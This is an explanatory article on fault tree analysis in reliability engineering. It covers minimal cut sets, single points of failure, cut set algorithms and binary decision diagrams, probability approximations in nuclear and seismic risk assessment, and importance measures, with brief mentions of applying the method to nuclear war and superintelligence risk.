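# Minimal cut sets and single points of failure in models of catastrophe

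## Fault trees, cut sets and single points of failure

A minimal cut set is a combination of events that together cause an unwanted outcome, but would not cause it if any one of them were left out. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set containing only one event, which causes the outcome by itself. Both terms come from reliability engineering, where analysts use them to find weak points in missiles, aircraft and nuclear power stations. More recently, researchers have applied the same analysis to nuclear war and to catastrophes that advanced AI might cause.

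Engineers usually find minimal cut sets by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that runs from one unwanted outcome down to the events that could cause it. The outcome is called the top event, and the events at the bottom, which the analyst chooses not to break down further, are called basic events. Logic gates connect the levels.

### Drawing a fault tree

The analyst begins with the top event and works backwards. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to "think myopically" by looking only for the immediate causes of the current event at each step. In its example, a faucet gives no water. The immediate causes are a blockage in the faucet or a lack of water reaching it. A burst pipe in the street may turn out to be the reason, but it is not an immediate cause. If no water is reaching the faucet, the analyst moves one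 step up the line to the next valve and looks for the immediate causes there. The procedure is deliberately slow, because an analyst who goes straight to the pipe in the street may miss a valve on the way.

Everything in the tree depends on the top event, so its wording must specify what counts as failure. Suppose a cooling system succeeds when two of its three pumps start and run for twelve hours. The top event is then that two pumps fail to start or fail to keep running for that long. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, in many cases because they never checked it with the decision-makers. Different top events need different trees, even for the same machine. Losing a rocket's crew, for example, has different causes from losing its mission. A fault tree therefore covers only one outcome, and only those causes of it that the analyst thought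 realistic.

Fault trees mainly use two kinds of gate, OR and AND. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs. For example, a valve may be shut because of a hardware fault or because a technician forgot to reopen it after a test. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. A spacecraft with two fuel cells and a battery, for example, loses power only when all three fail. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide to the method for aircraft designers, says to use OR if an event would cause the next one up by itself, and otherwise to work out what is necessary and sufficient for the next event and use AND. Most other gates are shorthand for combinations of these two. A voting gate, for instance, stands for "at least two of these three".

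The analyst also has to decide where to stop breaking events down into causes. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook*, ask whether an analysis of a telephone should go down to the screws or to the molecules. They answer that it depends on the purpose, and that anyone who wants a probability should stop at components for which failure data exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues add that the tree needs to go further down if the analyst cannot show that two events are independent. If both components draw on the same power supply, for example, the tree needs the extra level that contains the supply.

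A basic event can occur without anything breaking. In one of the NASA manual's examples, an operator raises a drawbridge at the wrong moment. The bridge responds correctly to the command, but the traffic is in danger. The manual calls this a fault and reserves the word "failure" for things that stop working properly.

### Cut sets in a plant with two pumps

Take a plant with two cooling pumps, either of which can supply all the cooling the plant needs. One shared control signal starts them both. The plant loses cooling if the control signal fails, or if both pumps fail. There are three basic events: S (the shared signal fails), P1 (the first pump fails) and P2 (the second pump fails). The fault tree looks like this:

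- The plant loses cooling (OR gate)
  - S: the shared control signal fails
  - Both pumps fail (AND gate)
    - P1: the first pump fails
    - P2: the second pump fails

A cut set is any set of basic events that causes the top event if all of them occur. With three basic events there are eight combinations to check, and five are cut sets.

| Basic events that occur | Does the plant lose cooling? | Kind of set |
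|---|---|---|
| None | No | Not a cut set |
| P1 | No | Not a cut set |
| P2 | No | Not a cut set |
| S | Yes | Minimal cut set |
| P1, P2 | Yes | Minimal cut set |
| S, P1 | Yes | Cut set, but P1 is superfluous |
| S, P2 | Yes | Cut set, but P2 is superfluous |
| S, P1, P2 | Yes | Cut set, but not minimal |

The minimal cut sets are {S} and {P1, P2}. A cut set is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that no longer causes a loss of cooling, so minimal cut sets can differ in size. {P1, P2} is minimal, although it is twice the size of {S}, because the plant keeps its cooling as long as the signal is intact and either pump works.

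The same definitions have an exact form, which uses a structure function. Give each basic event a variable that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The structure function φ takes all these values and returns 1 if the top event occurs and 0 if not. An AND gate returns the minimum of its inputs and an OR gate the maximum, so for the plant

φ(x_S, x_P1, x_P2) = max(x_S, min(x_P1, x_P2)).

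If S alone occurs, φ(1, 0, 0) = 1, and if only the first pump fails, φ(0, 1, 0) = 0. φ(C) is the value of the function when the events in a set C occur and no others do. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014), a survey of more than 150 papers, defines C as a cut set if φ(C) = 1, and as a minimal cut set if, in addition, φ(C′) = 0 for every smaller set C′ inside C.

The order of a minimal cut set is the number of basic events in it. {P1, P2} has order two, and {S} has order one, which makes S a single point of failure. Analysts often sort minimal cut sets by order before they have probabilities, because the sets of order one show where the design has no backup. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe such single failures as frequent weak links and the usual target of upgrades.

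The single point of failure is easy to see in a tree this small, but in a larger one it can be hard to spot beneath an AND gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can keep it running. The two processing units meet at an AND gate, so both must fail to cause the event above it. But one power supply feeds both units, so its failure appears as a basic event under each branch and is enough to make both fail.

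Their computer example also shows that a cut set's order depends on which conditions the analyst includes as events. The tree includes a basic event for the computer being in use, because a breakdown during planned downtime does no harm. The minimal cut set is therefore strictly {computer in use, power supply fails}, which has order two. An analyst who assumed the computer was in use would leave that event out and call the same machine's power supply a single point of failure.

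The shape of a fault tree matters less than its minimal cut sets. Andrews and Lunt point out in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that two engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system, but will get the same minimal cut sets if both have the logic right. In their tutorial, a tree in which A and B each appear twice and a simpler one in which only B is repeated both reduce to {B, D} and {A, B, C}.

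### Path sets

Cut sets describe how to cause the top event, and path sets describe how to prevent it. If no basic event in a path set occurs, the top event cannot happen. A path set is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a path set. In terms of the structure function, P is a path set if φ = 0 when no event in P occurs and every other basic event does.

The plant has two minimal path sets, {S, P1} and {S, P2}. If the control signal and the first pump both work, the plant has cooling whether or not the second pump runs. Preventing S alone is not enough, since both pumps could still fail, and keeping both pumps working is not enough either, since the signal could fail.

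Each minimal path set contains at least one event from every minimal cut set, because preventing the top event for certain requires blocking at least one event in each. *BFL* (Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga, 2022), a paper on a formal language for querying fault trees, gives a small tree for COVID-19 on a building site. The virus can get onto the site in two ways, each a minimal cut set of two events: an infected worker joins the team and nobody detects it, or the team uses an infected object and the disinfection goes wrong. Picking one event to block from each pair gives four minimal path sets, such as catching every infected worker and disinfecting properly. A minimal cut set of order one has only one event to pick, so a single point of failure, such as the control signal in the two-pump plant, belongs to every minimal path set.

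All this assumes that the system is coherent, meaning that a further failure never makes it safer. Real systems sometimes break this assumption. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a pump that can cause an explosion if the safety valve has failed, but not if the pump itself has broken down. Analysts mostly exclude such cases with a rule that Andrews and Lunt phrase as "assume no miracles", under which a component's failure is left out of the tree if it would happen to stop an accident. The rule is cautious because it ignores some of the ways in which chance could prevent an accident.

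### From missile silos to AI

Ericson (1999) credits fault tree analysis to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed it for the US Air Force in about 1961 to study whether the launch controls of the Minuteman, a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile, could cause an accidental launch. Boeing then applied the method to the whole missile system. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) also gives 1961, while Boeing's aircraft guide gives 1962, the year of the Bell Labs report.

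Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (about 1963) reprints part of the Bell Labs report, including what must be one of the earliest fault trees in print. Its top event is the rupture of a household hot-water tank. The tank ruptures if the relief valve fails (A) and the heating stays on because the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails. The engineers wrote this as F = A(B + C + D), with "+" for OR. The minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, so there is no single point of failure. The relief valve by itself is a minimal path set. The engineers noticed that a faucet stuck open would relieve the pressure and save the tank, but they left this out of the tree, much as the "no miracles" rule would later require.

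Boeing set two top events for the missile. One was an inadvertent launch, in which faults ignite the first stage without any order to fire. The other was a faulty launch, in which a missile fired on orders drops an armed warhead outside its target area. The plan required a probability for each. The Bell Labs engineers were wary of such figures. They wrote that their own results were "not sacred", and that people tend to trust a number once it exists and forget how uncertain its basis is.

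Civilian use grew unevenly. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early Apollo calculation put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home so low that NASA turned away from numerical risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, adopted it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes, and used them with failure data to estimate how often reactors would have serious accidents. Engineers call this kind of estimate a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). That same year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began teaching a course on the technique to its staff and contractors, and the handbook by Vesely and colleagues developed from that course. Much later, researchers who study global catastrophes, including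 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, drew fault trees for an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and for a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence.

Fault tree analysis has assumed from the start that failures are random, and this assumption is harder to maintain for superintelligence than for reactors. One of Boeing's ground rules for the Minuteman trees is that failures occur "in a random manner", and the plan's definition of a fault excludes human intervention. The later aircraft guide does count deliberate human error, such as a crew member throwing the wrong switch on purpose, but Boeing treats it as another event whose frequency can be estimated from tests and records. That treatment does not easily fit an attacker, meaning any agent, human or AI, that chooses which basic events to bring about. The structure function of the two-pump plant is the same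 whether the control signal fails through corrosion or because someone has cut the wire, so {S} is a minimal cut set either way. But the frequency of corrosion is very little help in estimating how soon a saboteur who has seen the diagram will cut the wire. This raises the question of whether a method built for random breakdowns is still useful when an agent chooses what breaks.

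## How a fault tree is reduced to its minimal cut sets

To analyze either corrosion or sabotage, the analyst first needs a list of the minimal cut sets. For the plant with two pumps, checking all eight combinations of events was enough. But each additional basic event doubles the number of combinations, so thirty events have more than a billion. Analysts therefore use algorithms that work through the tree's gates without checking most of the combinations.

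### Working from the top down

The classic algorithm is MOCUS, short for "method of obtaining cut sets". PTC's *Qualitative Analysis*, a help page for the company's fault tree software, credits it to Fussell and Vesely in 1972 and says the software still uses it.

In a slightly larger version of the plant, each pump sits in its own cooling line with a valve, and both lines share one power supply. Either line can still provide all the cooling.

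- The plant loses cooling (OR gate)
  - S: the shared control signal fails
  - G1: both lines fail (AND gate)
    - G2: the first line fails (OR gate)
      - P1: the first pump fails
      - V1: the first valve sticks shut
      - E: the shared power supply fails
    - G3: the second line fails (OR gate)
      - P2: the second pump fails
      - V2: the second valve sticks shut
      - E: the shared power supply fails

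There are six basic events, and E appears in two branches.

MOCUS keeps a table in which each row is a combination that would cause the top event. It starts with the top event alone and replaces one gate at a time with that gate's inputs. It puts all the inputs of an AND gate in the same row, which makes the row longer. It puts each input of an OR gate in its own copy of the row, which makes the table longer. Each column below is the whole table at one stage.

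| Top event replaced (OR) | G1 replaced (AND) | G2 replaced (OR) | G3 replaced (OR) | After the final pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | S | S | S |
| G1 | G2, G3 | P1, G3 | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
| | | | P1, V2 | P1, V2 |
| | | | P1, E | deleted |
| | | V1, G3 | V1, P2 | V1, P2 |
| | | | V1, V2 | V1, V2 |
| | | | V1, E | deleted |
| | | E, G3 | E, P2 | deleted |
| | | | E, V2 | deleted |
| | | | E, E | E |

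Once no gates remain, every row is a cut set, but not necessarily a minimal one. The final pass applies two laws of Boolean algebra, in which X·Y means "X and Y" and X + Y means "X or Y". The first law, X·X = X, removes repeated events within a row, so the last row, which lists the power failure twice, shrinks from E, E to E. The second, X + X·Y = X, is known as absorption. If a power failure alone is enough to stop the cooling, a power failure together with a broken pump is not a minimal cut set. MOCUS therefore deletes every row that contains all the events of another row, which here means the four rows that pair E with another event.

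Six minimal cut sets remain: {S}, {E}, {P1, P2}, {P1, V2}, {V1, P2} and {V1, V2}. E is a second single point of failure because it appears in both branches. If each line had its own power supply, E1 and E2, the last row would be {E1, E2}, a set of order two, and the final pass would delete nothing. An engineer who gave the shared supply a different name in each branch would wrongly get the same result, because the algorithm identifies repeated events only by name. The mistake would carry over into any probability calculated from the cut sets. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that an AND gate fed twice by one event of probability 0.1 also has probability 0.1, while treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01.

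If no basic event is repeated in the tree, the final pass changes nothing. Jahanian runs MOCUS on a safety system with seven basic events, none repeated, and the last table already lists the minimal cut sets, which are seven pairs of events.

### Working from the bottom up

The bottom-up method, whose best-known version is MICSUP, uses the same algebra but starts with the lowest gates and combines their cut sets on the way to the top. In the plant, G2 gives P1 + V1 + E and G3 gives P2 + V2 + E. G1 is an AND gate, so the method multiplies the two expressions into nine terms, and the two laws reduce these to E + P1·P2 + P1·V2 + V1·P2 + V1·V2. Adding S at the top completes the list.

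Ruijters and Stoelinga note that working upwards usually takes more computation because there are fewer chances to simplify along the way. But it also gives the minimal cut sets of every gate, as well as those of the top event. An engineer responsible for only the first cooling line could read its three single points of failure from G2's minimal cut sets.

### Binary decision diagrams

Most modern tools can also convert the tree into a binary decision diagram (BDD). This is a network of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether one basic event has occurred, and every route through it ends in 1 (the top event occurs) or 0 (it does not). The conversion rests on a formula called the Shannon expansion, which splits the structure function φ according to whether an event x occurs:

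φ = x·φ(with x = 1) + (not x)·φ(with x = 0).

Setting an event x to true and then to false splits the fault tree's function into two halves, neither of which contains x. Splitting the halves on a second event, then a third, eventually leaves only ones and zeros. Wherever two branches reach the same remaining function, the program merges them, which keeps the binary decision diagram small. In practice, programs often build small diagrams for the lower gates and combine them on the way up, as *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes.

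If the program asks about S first, then P1, V1, P2, V2 and E, the plant's diagram has six nodes:

| Event | If it has occurred, go to | If not, go to |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | P1 |
| P1 | P2 | V1 |
| V1 | P2 | E |
| P2 | 1 | V2 |
| V2 | 1 | E |
| E | 1 | 0 |

The third row shows why merging is possible. If the first line's pump and valve both work, only a power failure can stop that line, and that would stop the second line too. The second line's pump and valve no longer matter, so the diagram goes straight to E.

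To find cut sets, the program follows every route that ends in 1 and collects the events answered "yes". The plant has eight such routes. Six give the minimal cut sets, and the other two give {P1, E} and {V1, E}, which are not minimal. The program removes these two with an operator called "without", which compares the sets on the "yes" and "no" branches at each node and drops any "yes" set that contains a "no" set. At P1, for example, both branches contain {E}. Because {E} is on the "no" branch, a power failure stops the cooling even if the first pump works, so P1 is unnecessary in {P1, E}. This removal works only for coherent systems.

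The order of the questions can affect which routes the diagram contains, and it can affect the diagram's size even more. If the program had asked about E straight after S, all the plant's routes would have been minimal and "without" would have had nothing to remove. Suppose a system has ten pairs of components and fails when both members of any pair fail. Asking about the two members of each pair one after the other gives a diagram with 20 nodes. Asking about all ten first members and then all ten second members gives 2,046, because the diagram must represent which first members have failed. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, note that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every tree. Tools therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as taking events in the order they appear when the tree is read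 down one branch at a time.

Basgöze and colleagues tested this method on 215 fault trees, the largest of which had more than 1,500 basic events. They limited each calculation to five minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory. Their tool found all the minimal cut sets of the trees for fire sprinklers, railway stations and canal-lock components in under a second. It exceeded the limits on some of the larger trees, including one that it could solve with one order of events but not with another. Another program, which ordered events slightly differently, built diagrams less than a tenth the size for some large trees.

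### Why the list can be too long to write out

A better algorithm helps only up to a point, because the list of minimal cut sets can be very long. Suppose a plant has four cooling lines, any one of which is enough to cool it, and each line has 20 parts whose failure would stop that line. A minimal cut set takes one part from each line, so 80 basic events produce 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 minimal cut sets. A fifth line raises the number to 3.2 million. In general, k lines with m parts each have m^k minimal cut sets, so the number grows exponentially with the number of lines. Voting gates can also lengthen the list, since a gate triggered by any 10 of 20 failures represents 184,756 combinations.

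A BDD can store the 160,000 sets in 80 nodes if it takes the lines one at a time, but anyone who wants to read the sets still has to write them all out. Adding the fifth line makes the plant safer, but it also makes the list twenty times longer, and every set on the new list has order five. Analysts don't need most of these sets, so they use a cutoff to leave them out.

Two common cutoffs discard every set above a chosen order or every set below a chosen probability. Both shorten the result and save work during the calculation. As MOCUS expands a row, the number of different basic events in it never falls and the probability of the combination never rises, so the program can drop the row as soon as it crosses the limit.

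A cutoff by order needs no failure data, and Ruijters and Stoelinga consider it good enough in many cases because several components are unlikely to fail together. But it can discard likely sets when the events are common. Five independent conditions that each hold half the time coincide about 3% of the time, far more often than two rare breakdowns. The result also depends on what the analyst counted as an event. In the tree for the computer with two processors, keeping only sets of order one would omit the power supply, because its failure is paired with the basic event "computer in use".

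A cutoff by probability avoids the first of these problems but can discard many small risks. *Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010) gives an example in which an analyst keeps a thousand sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The sets kept add up to 10⁻⁶ and the discarded ones to 10⁻⁵, so most of the risk is missing. The error always makes the system look safer, and an analyst can't tell from the shortened list how large it is.

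Epstein and Rauzy built exact BDDs for a large nuclear model with 181 accident sequences and used them to check the results of the usual method. The usual method gave wrong frequencies for a significant proportion of the sequences. This casts doubt on the whole method more than on cutoffs in particular, because the method also uses approximate probability formulas, some of which err in the opposite direction from cutoffs. Epstein and Rauzy acknowledge that they tested only one model.

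A discarded cut set can also become important later. Its probability was low given the failure rates in the model, but those rates change when a component ages or is out of service for repair. An attacker can target the components in a discarded set as easily as those in a set that was kept.

Current software tries to limit these problems by combining the two approaches. *Quantitative FTA*, Ansys' manual for a commercial tool, explains that the tool's default BDD calculation does not depend on the cutoff, whereas results computed from the cut sets can change with it. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes how the nuclear industry tool RiskSpectrum splits an already generated list of cut sets. It builds a BDD for the sets that carry nearly all the probability and uses a cruder, conservative formula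 for the rest. This method has trouble with strong earthquakes, which make many components likely to fail at once. Many sets then matter, and if they are long, the BDD becomes too large for the computer's memory. The new version of the software groups some of the less important sets into blocks and treats each block as a single event in the BDD.

### Newer ways to search

Some newer methods produce the most useful sets first, so that an analyst can stop early. One uses a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and returns examples of how it can go wrong. It needs no fault tree, only a model of the system that includes the possible failures. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets*, tried this on the hydraulics of the Airbus A320. Their model had eleven components that could fail, and the top event was the loss of at least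 two of the three hydraulic circuits. Their program looks for sets of order one, then order two, and so on, and rules out each set it finds. Every set it finds is minimal because it has already found all the smaller ones.

The A320 model had no single point of failure. It had 21 minimal cut sets: five of order two, ten of order three and six of order four. The search took 13 minutes on a laptop. A version that looked for sets in no particular sequence, and had to test each one for superfluous members, took 65 minutes. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (Bozzano, 2017) describes a later model-checking method that also searches from lower to higher orders. It can give lower and upper bounds on the full collection of sets at any moment, so an analyst who stops early has some idea of what is missing.

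Other methods solve narrower problems. *Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT* (Barrère and Hankin, 2020) looks only for the most probable minimal cut set, by turning the tree into an optimisation problem for a logic solver. *Fast-MCS* (2026) presents an open-source tool that derives a network's minimal cut sets from its minimal path sets. A network fails only when every path set has lost at least one member, so the tool can convert path sets into cut sets without trying every combination of nodes.

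Quantum computing is still only a proposed way to find minimal cut sets. San Martín Silva and López Droguett (2024), in *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification*, designed an algorithm that makes a quantum computer more likely to produce minimal cut sets when it samples combinations of events at random. They tested it on a tree with eight basic events, where 16 of the 256 possible combinations are minimal cut sets. By their calculation, it would need 55 samples on average to find all 16, while ordinary random sampling would need 865. But each of the 55 samples takes nine rounds of quantum processing that the comparison doesn't count, and a conventional program could check all 256 combinations. They ran the algorithm on a simulator because the quantum computers of the time were too small and made too many errors. Saidi, Deleplanque and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Annealing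 Approaches for Minimal Cut Set Identification in Fault Trees*, tried a different kind of quantum computing and found that hardware limits prevented it from finding every set in larger trees.

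## Why small cut sets usually dominate the risk, and when they do not

A list of minimal cut sets shows how a system can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. To calculate that likelihood, the analyst gives each basic event a probability and combines the probabilities. The usual formulas assume that the basic events are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other failure more or less likely. The probability of a cut set is then the product of the probabilities of its events.

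Suppose that when the plant with two pumps needs cooling, the shared control signal fails with probability 0.0001 and each pump fails with probability 0.02. The single point of failure {S} has probability 0.0001. If the pumps fail independently, {P1, P2} has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

### From cut sets to the top event

The plant loses cooling if either set occurs. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.0005, but this double-counts the cases in which the signal and both pumps all fail. If all three events are independent, that overlap has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.0004 = 0.00000004. Subtracting it gives the exact probability, 0.00049996.

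The same correction works for any number of cut sets C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the sets, subtracts the overlap of every two sets, adds back the overlap of every three, and continues with alternating signs. This is the inclusion–exclusion formula:

P(top event) = Σ P(Cᵢ) − Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ) + Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ and Cₖ) − …

The formula is true whether or not the events are independent, but analysts normally rely on independence to work out the overlaps. Andrews and Lunt give an example with four minimal cut sets, {A}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {D, E, F}, in which every event is independent and has probability 0.1. The sets add up to 0.121. Subtracting the two-way overlaps gives 0.11779, adding the three-way overlaps gives 0.117911, and subtracting the last overlap gives the exact answer, 0.11791. (Their slides print 0.117901, because of a slip in adding the three-way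 overlaps.)

A real system can have far too many overlaps to calculate. Andrews and Lunt point out that 100,000 cut sets have about five billion two-way overlaps and 170 trillion three-way ones. Analysts therefore tend to use one of two shortcuts.

The rare-event approximation stops after the first sum and ignores every overlap:

P(top event) ≈ Σ P(Cᵢ).

For the plant this gives 0.0005, which is too high by less than 0.01%. The sum is never too low if the cut set probabilities are right, and those usually depend on the independence assumption. According to Vesely and colleagues, the sum is generally within 10% of the true value when the top event's probability is below 0.1.

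The other shortcut is the minimal cut upper bound:

P(top event) ≤ 1 − Π(1 − P(Cᵢ)).

Here 1 − P(Cᵢ) is the probability that cut set Cᵢ does not occur. The product of these probabilities over all the sets is the probability that no set occurs, and 1 minus that product is the probability that at least one does. The formula is exact if the basic events are independent and no event belongs to more than one set, as in the two-pump plant.

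When sets share events, the bound is too high, even if the events are independent. In Andrews and Lunt's example, a failure of B makes both {B, C} and {B, D} more likely, so the probability that both sets occur is higher than the product of their probabilities. The bound therefore subtracts too little for the overlap and gives 0.11879. This is still closer to the exact value than the plain sum is, and the bound, unlike the sum, can never exceed 1.

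### Why one event can outweigh a thousand pairs

If all basic events are independent and have the same probability p, a cut set of order k has probability pᵏ. Each extra event multiplies the probability by p, so when events are rare, cut sets quickly become negligible as their order grows. It takes p ÷ pᵏ = p^−(k−1) sets of order k for their summed probabilities to equal that of one single point of failure.

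| Probability of each event | Pairs needed | Sets of order three needed | Sets of order four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 37 |

The top row shows why engineers look for single points of failure first. *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial by John Weglian (2026) of the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, gives an example tree with one minimal cut set of order one, one of order two and three of order three. The top event has a probability of about 0.0101. If the single point of failure, A, could never occur, that would fall to about 0.0001. Event C appears in all three sets of order three, yet making C certain to occur raises the top event's probability only to 0.0104.

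Vesely and colleagues also use a probability of 0.001 to illustrate the argument, but they warn that order gives only a rough ranking because real components differ. The differences can be large. In Andrews and Lunt's case study of a tank that can overfill, two relays in the controls fail at the same rate, six times per 100,000 hours. Operators notice at once when relay R2 fails and repair it in about ten hours, so it is out of action about 0.06% of the time. Relay R1 belongs to a backup circuit that they inspect only every six months, so it can stay broken for months before anyone finds out. On average it is out of action about 12% of the time, 200 times as much as R2.

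R2 is the tank's only single point of failure and accounts for 78% of the risk. The eight minimal cut sets of order two make up almost all the rest. If every part were as rarely out of action as R2, and all failed independently, those eight pairs would contribute only about half a per cent of the risk. Judging by order alone would therefore identify the most important set here but greatly understate how much the pairs matter.

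### When failures are likely

In the bottom row of the table, where each event has probability 0.3, far fewer pairs are needed to match a single point of failure than in the top row. Adding the pairs' probabilities gives 3.3 pairs, and allowing for overlaps between independent pairs with no events in common raises this to 3.8. A design with one single point of failure and ten such pairs would get most of its risk from the pairs.

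High probabilities also make the rare-event approximation inaccurate. Suppose a model has ten minimal cut sets of three events each, with no event in more than one set. If all events are independent and have probability 0.5, each set has probability 0.125, and the ten add up to 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. The true value is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 0.74. The upper bound equals this value because the sets share no events.

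It does much worse for the earlier plant with four cooling lines of 20 parts each and 160,000 minimal cut sets. Any failed part stops its line, so if all the parts fail independently, the exact probability that all four lines fail is (1 − (1 − p)²⁰)⁴.

| Probability that each part fails | Exact probability that all four lines fail | Sum of the cut sets | Minimal cut upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
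| 0.001 | 0.00000015 | 0.00000016 | 0.00000016 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 16 | more than 0.9999 |

At 0.001 both shortcuts work well, and a single point of failure with the same probability would carry about 6,500 times as much risk as all 160,000 sets together. At 0.1 the ranking reverses, and all four lines are six times as likely to fail together as a single part is to fail. The 10% rule of thumb fails in the middle row, where the top event's probability is far below 0.1 but both shortcuts are about 45% too high, because each part appears in 8,000 different sets and the overlaps add up.

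### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem when they modelled earthquakes. A strong earthquake is rare, so every cut set that includes one has a low frequency, even if the shaking is very likely to make the components fail. That low frequency can hide how heavily the sets overlap.

The error can even produce impossible results. Han (2023), in *Comparison of Various Quantification Approaches for Seismic PSA*, used a simplified plant model small enough to solve exactly with a BDD. As the shaking grew stronger, the rare-event approximation increasingly overestimated the probability of core damage given the earthquake, until the estimate exceeded 1.

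Jahanian describes a partial remedy for cases like this that takes little work. The analyst removes any event that belongs to every cut set, such as the earthquake, applies the upper bound to what remains, and then multiplies the result by the removed event's probability. This keeps the answer below the probability of the earthquake, but it doesn't correct for events that belong to many of the cut sets but not all.

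In models of real plants, these errors can be large enough to matter. In *A Simple Approach to Calculate CDF with Non-rare Events* (CDF is core damage frequency), Lim (2021) examined an earthquake model for a South Korean plant. For one accident sequence, the usual rare-event approximation gave 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year, while a calculation that converted many of the cut sets into a binary decision diagram (BDD) gave 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the approximation overestimated the frequency by a factor of almost four.

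In *Comparison of MCUB and MCS BDD Fault Tree Solution Algorithms*, Zvoncek and Nusbaumer (2018) recalculated the risk at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, replacing the upper bound with a BDD for most of the cut sets. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a third, from 1.55 to 1.03 per million years. The estimate for earthquakes fell by 43%, but those for coolant leaks and the plant's other internal faults fell by only about 5%. Some of the reduction came from the new calculation's more careful treatment of the safety systems that work during an accident.

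An uneven error matters more than a uniform one because it changes which risks look worst. Earthquakes made up 63% of Leibstadt's estimated core damage frequency before the change and 52% after it. The same problem can arise without an earthquake. The estimated risk of fuel damage from fires while the reactor is shut down fell by two-thirds, mainly because the cut sets contained likely events such as human errors and the planned maintenance of an important safety system. An operator who relied on the old figures might have spent too much on fire protection.

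A common guide is that the error becomes serious when failure probabilities reach about 0.1, though the threshold depends on the model. *A hybrid approach of partially applying BDD for seismic PSA quantification* (Han, 2024) tested the usual method at two earthquake strengths, using a simulation with a billion samples as the benchmark. In the stronger earthquake, several components had failure probabilities above 0.1, and the method's estimate of the probability of one accident sequence was 2.7 times the benchmark. In the weaker one, where the failure probabilities were about 0.04 or less, the estimate for the same sequence was only 12% too high.

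In Han's stronger earthquake, the total was still only 1% too high, because most of it came from three other sequences that Han had solved exactly. Bäckström and colleagues add that if an earthquake has an 80% chance of melting the core, a conservative estimate cannot be far wrong. But they want a more accurate one, because a model that treats core damage as certain cannot show which safety measures would help.

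The upper bound can also be too low. It is safe only for coherent systems, in which a working component never contributes to system failure. Zvoncek and Nusbaumer built a small example in which the system fails if C fails, if X and A both fail, or if B fails while X works. If every failure is independent and has probability 0.2, the exact answer is 0.36, but the upper bound formula gives 0.355. The second and third combinations cannot occur together, because X cannot fail and work at the same time, yet the formula subtracts an overlap for them.

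### Which component matters most

Analysts use importance measures to rank the basic events and decide what to fix, because the probability of the top event does not show this. In *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, Lambert (1975) was already using them to design systems and diagnose failures. Three common measures rank the events quite differently for the two-pump plant, where the signal fails with probability 0.0001 and each pump with probability 0.02, all independently.

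| Measure | Control signal | Each pump |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 0.9996 | 0.02 |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Risk achievement worth | 2,000 | 40 |

Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if a basic event is certain to occur, minus the top event's probability if that basic event cannot occur. If the basic events are independent, this equals the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where this event determines the outcome. The signal determines whether the plant has cooling unless both pumps have failed, so its importance is 1 − 0.0004 = 0.9996. The first pump determines the outcome only if the second has failed and the signal works, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.9999, or about 0.02.

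Birnbaum importance helps a designer compare changes because it shows how much the top event's probability falls for a given reduction in the probability of one event. Reducing the signal's failure probability by 0.00005 lowers the plant's risk by almost 0.00005, while the same reduction for one pump lowers it by only 0.000001. But the measure doesn't account for how likely a component is to fail, and a pump that fails one time in 50 may be much easier to improve than a signal that fails one time in 10,000.

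Fussell–Vesely importance does take this into account. It is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing the basic event. If we again assume independence, {S} contributes 0.0001 of the plant's 0.0005, or 20%, and {P1, P2} contributes the other 80%. Each pump has an importance of 0.8 because both must fail for their cut set to occur, so the values for the three events add up to more than 1.

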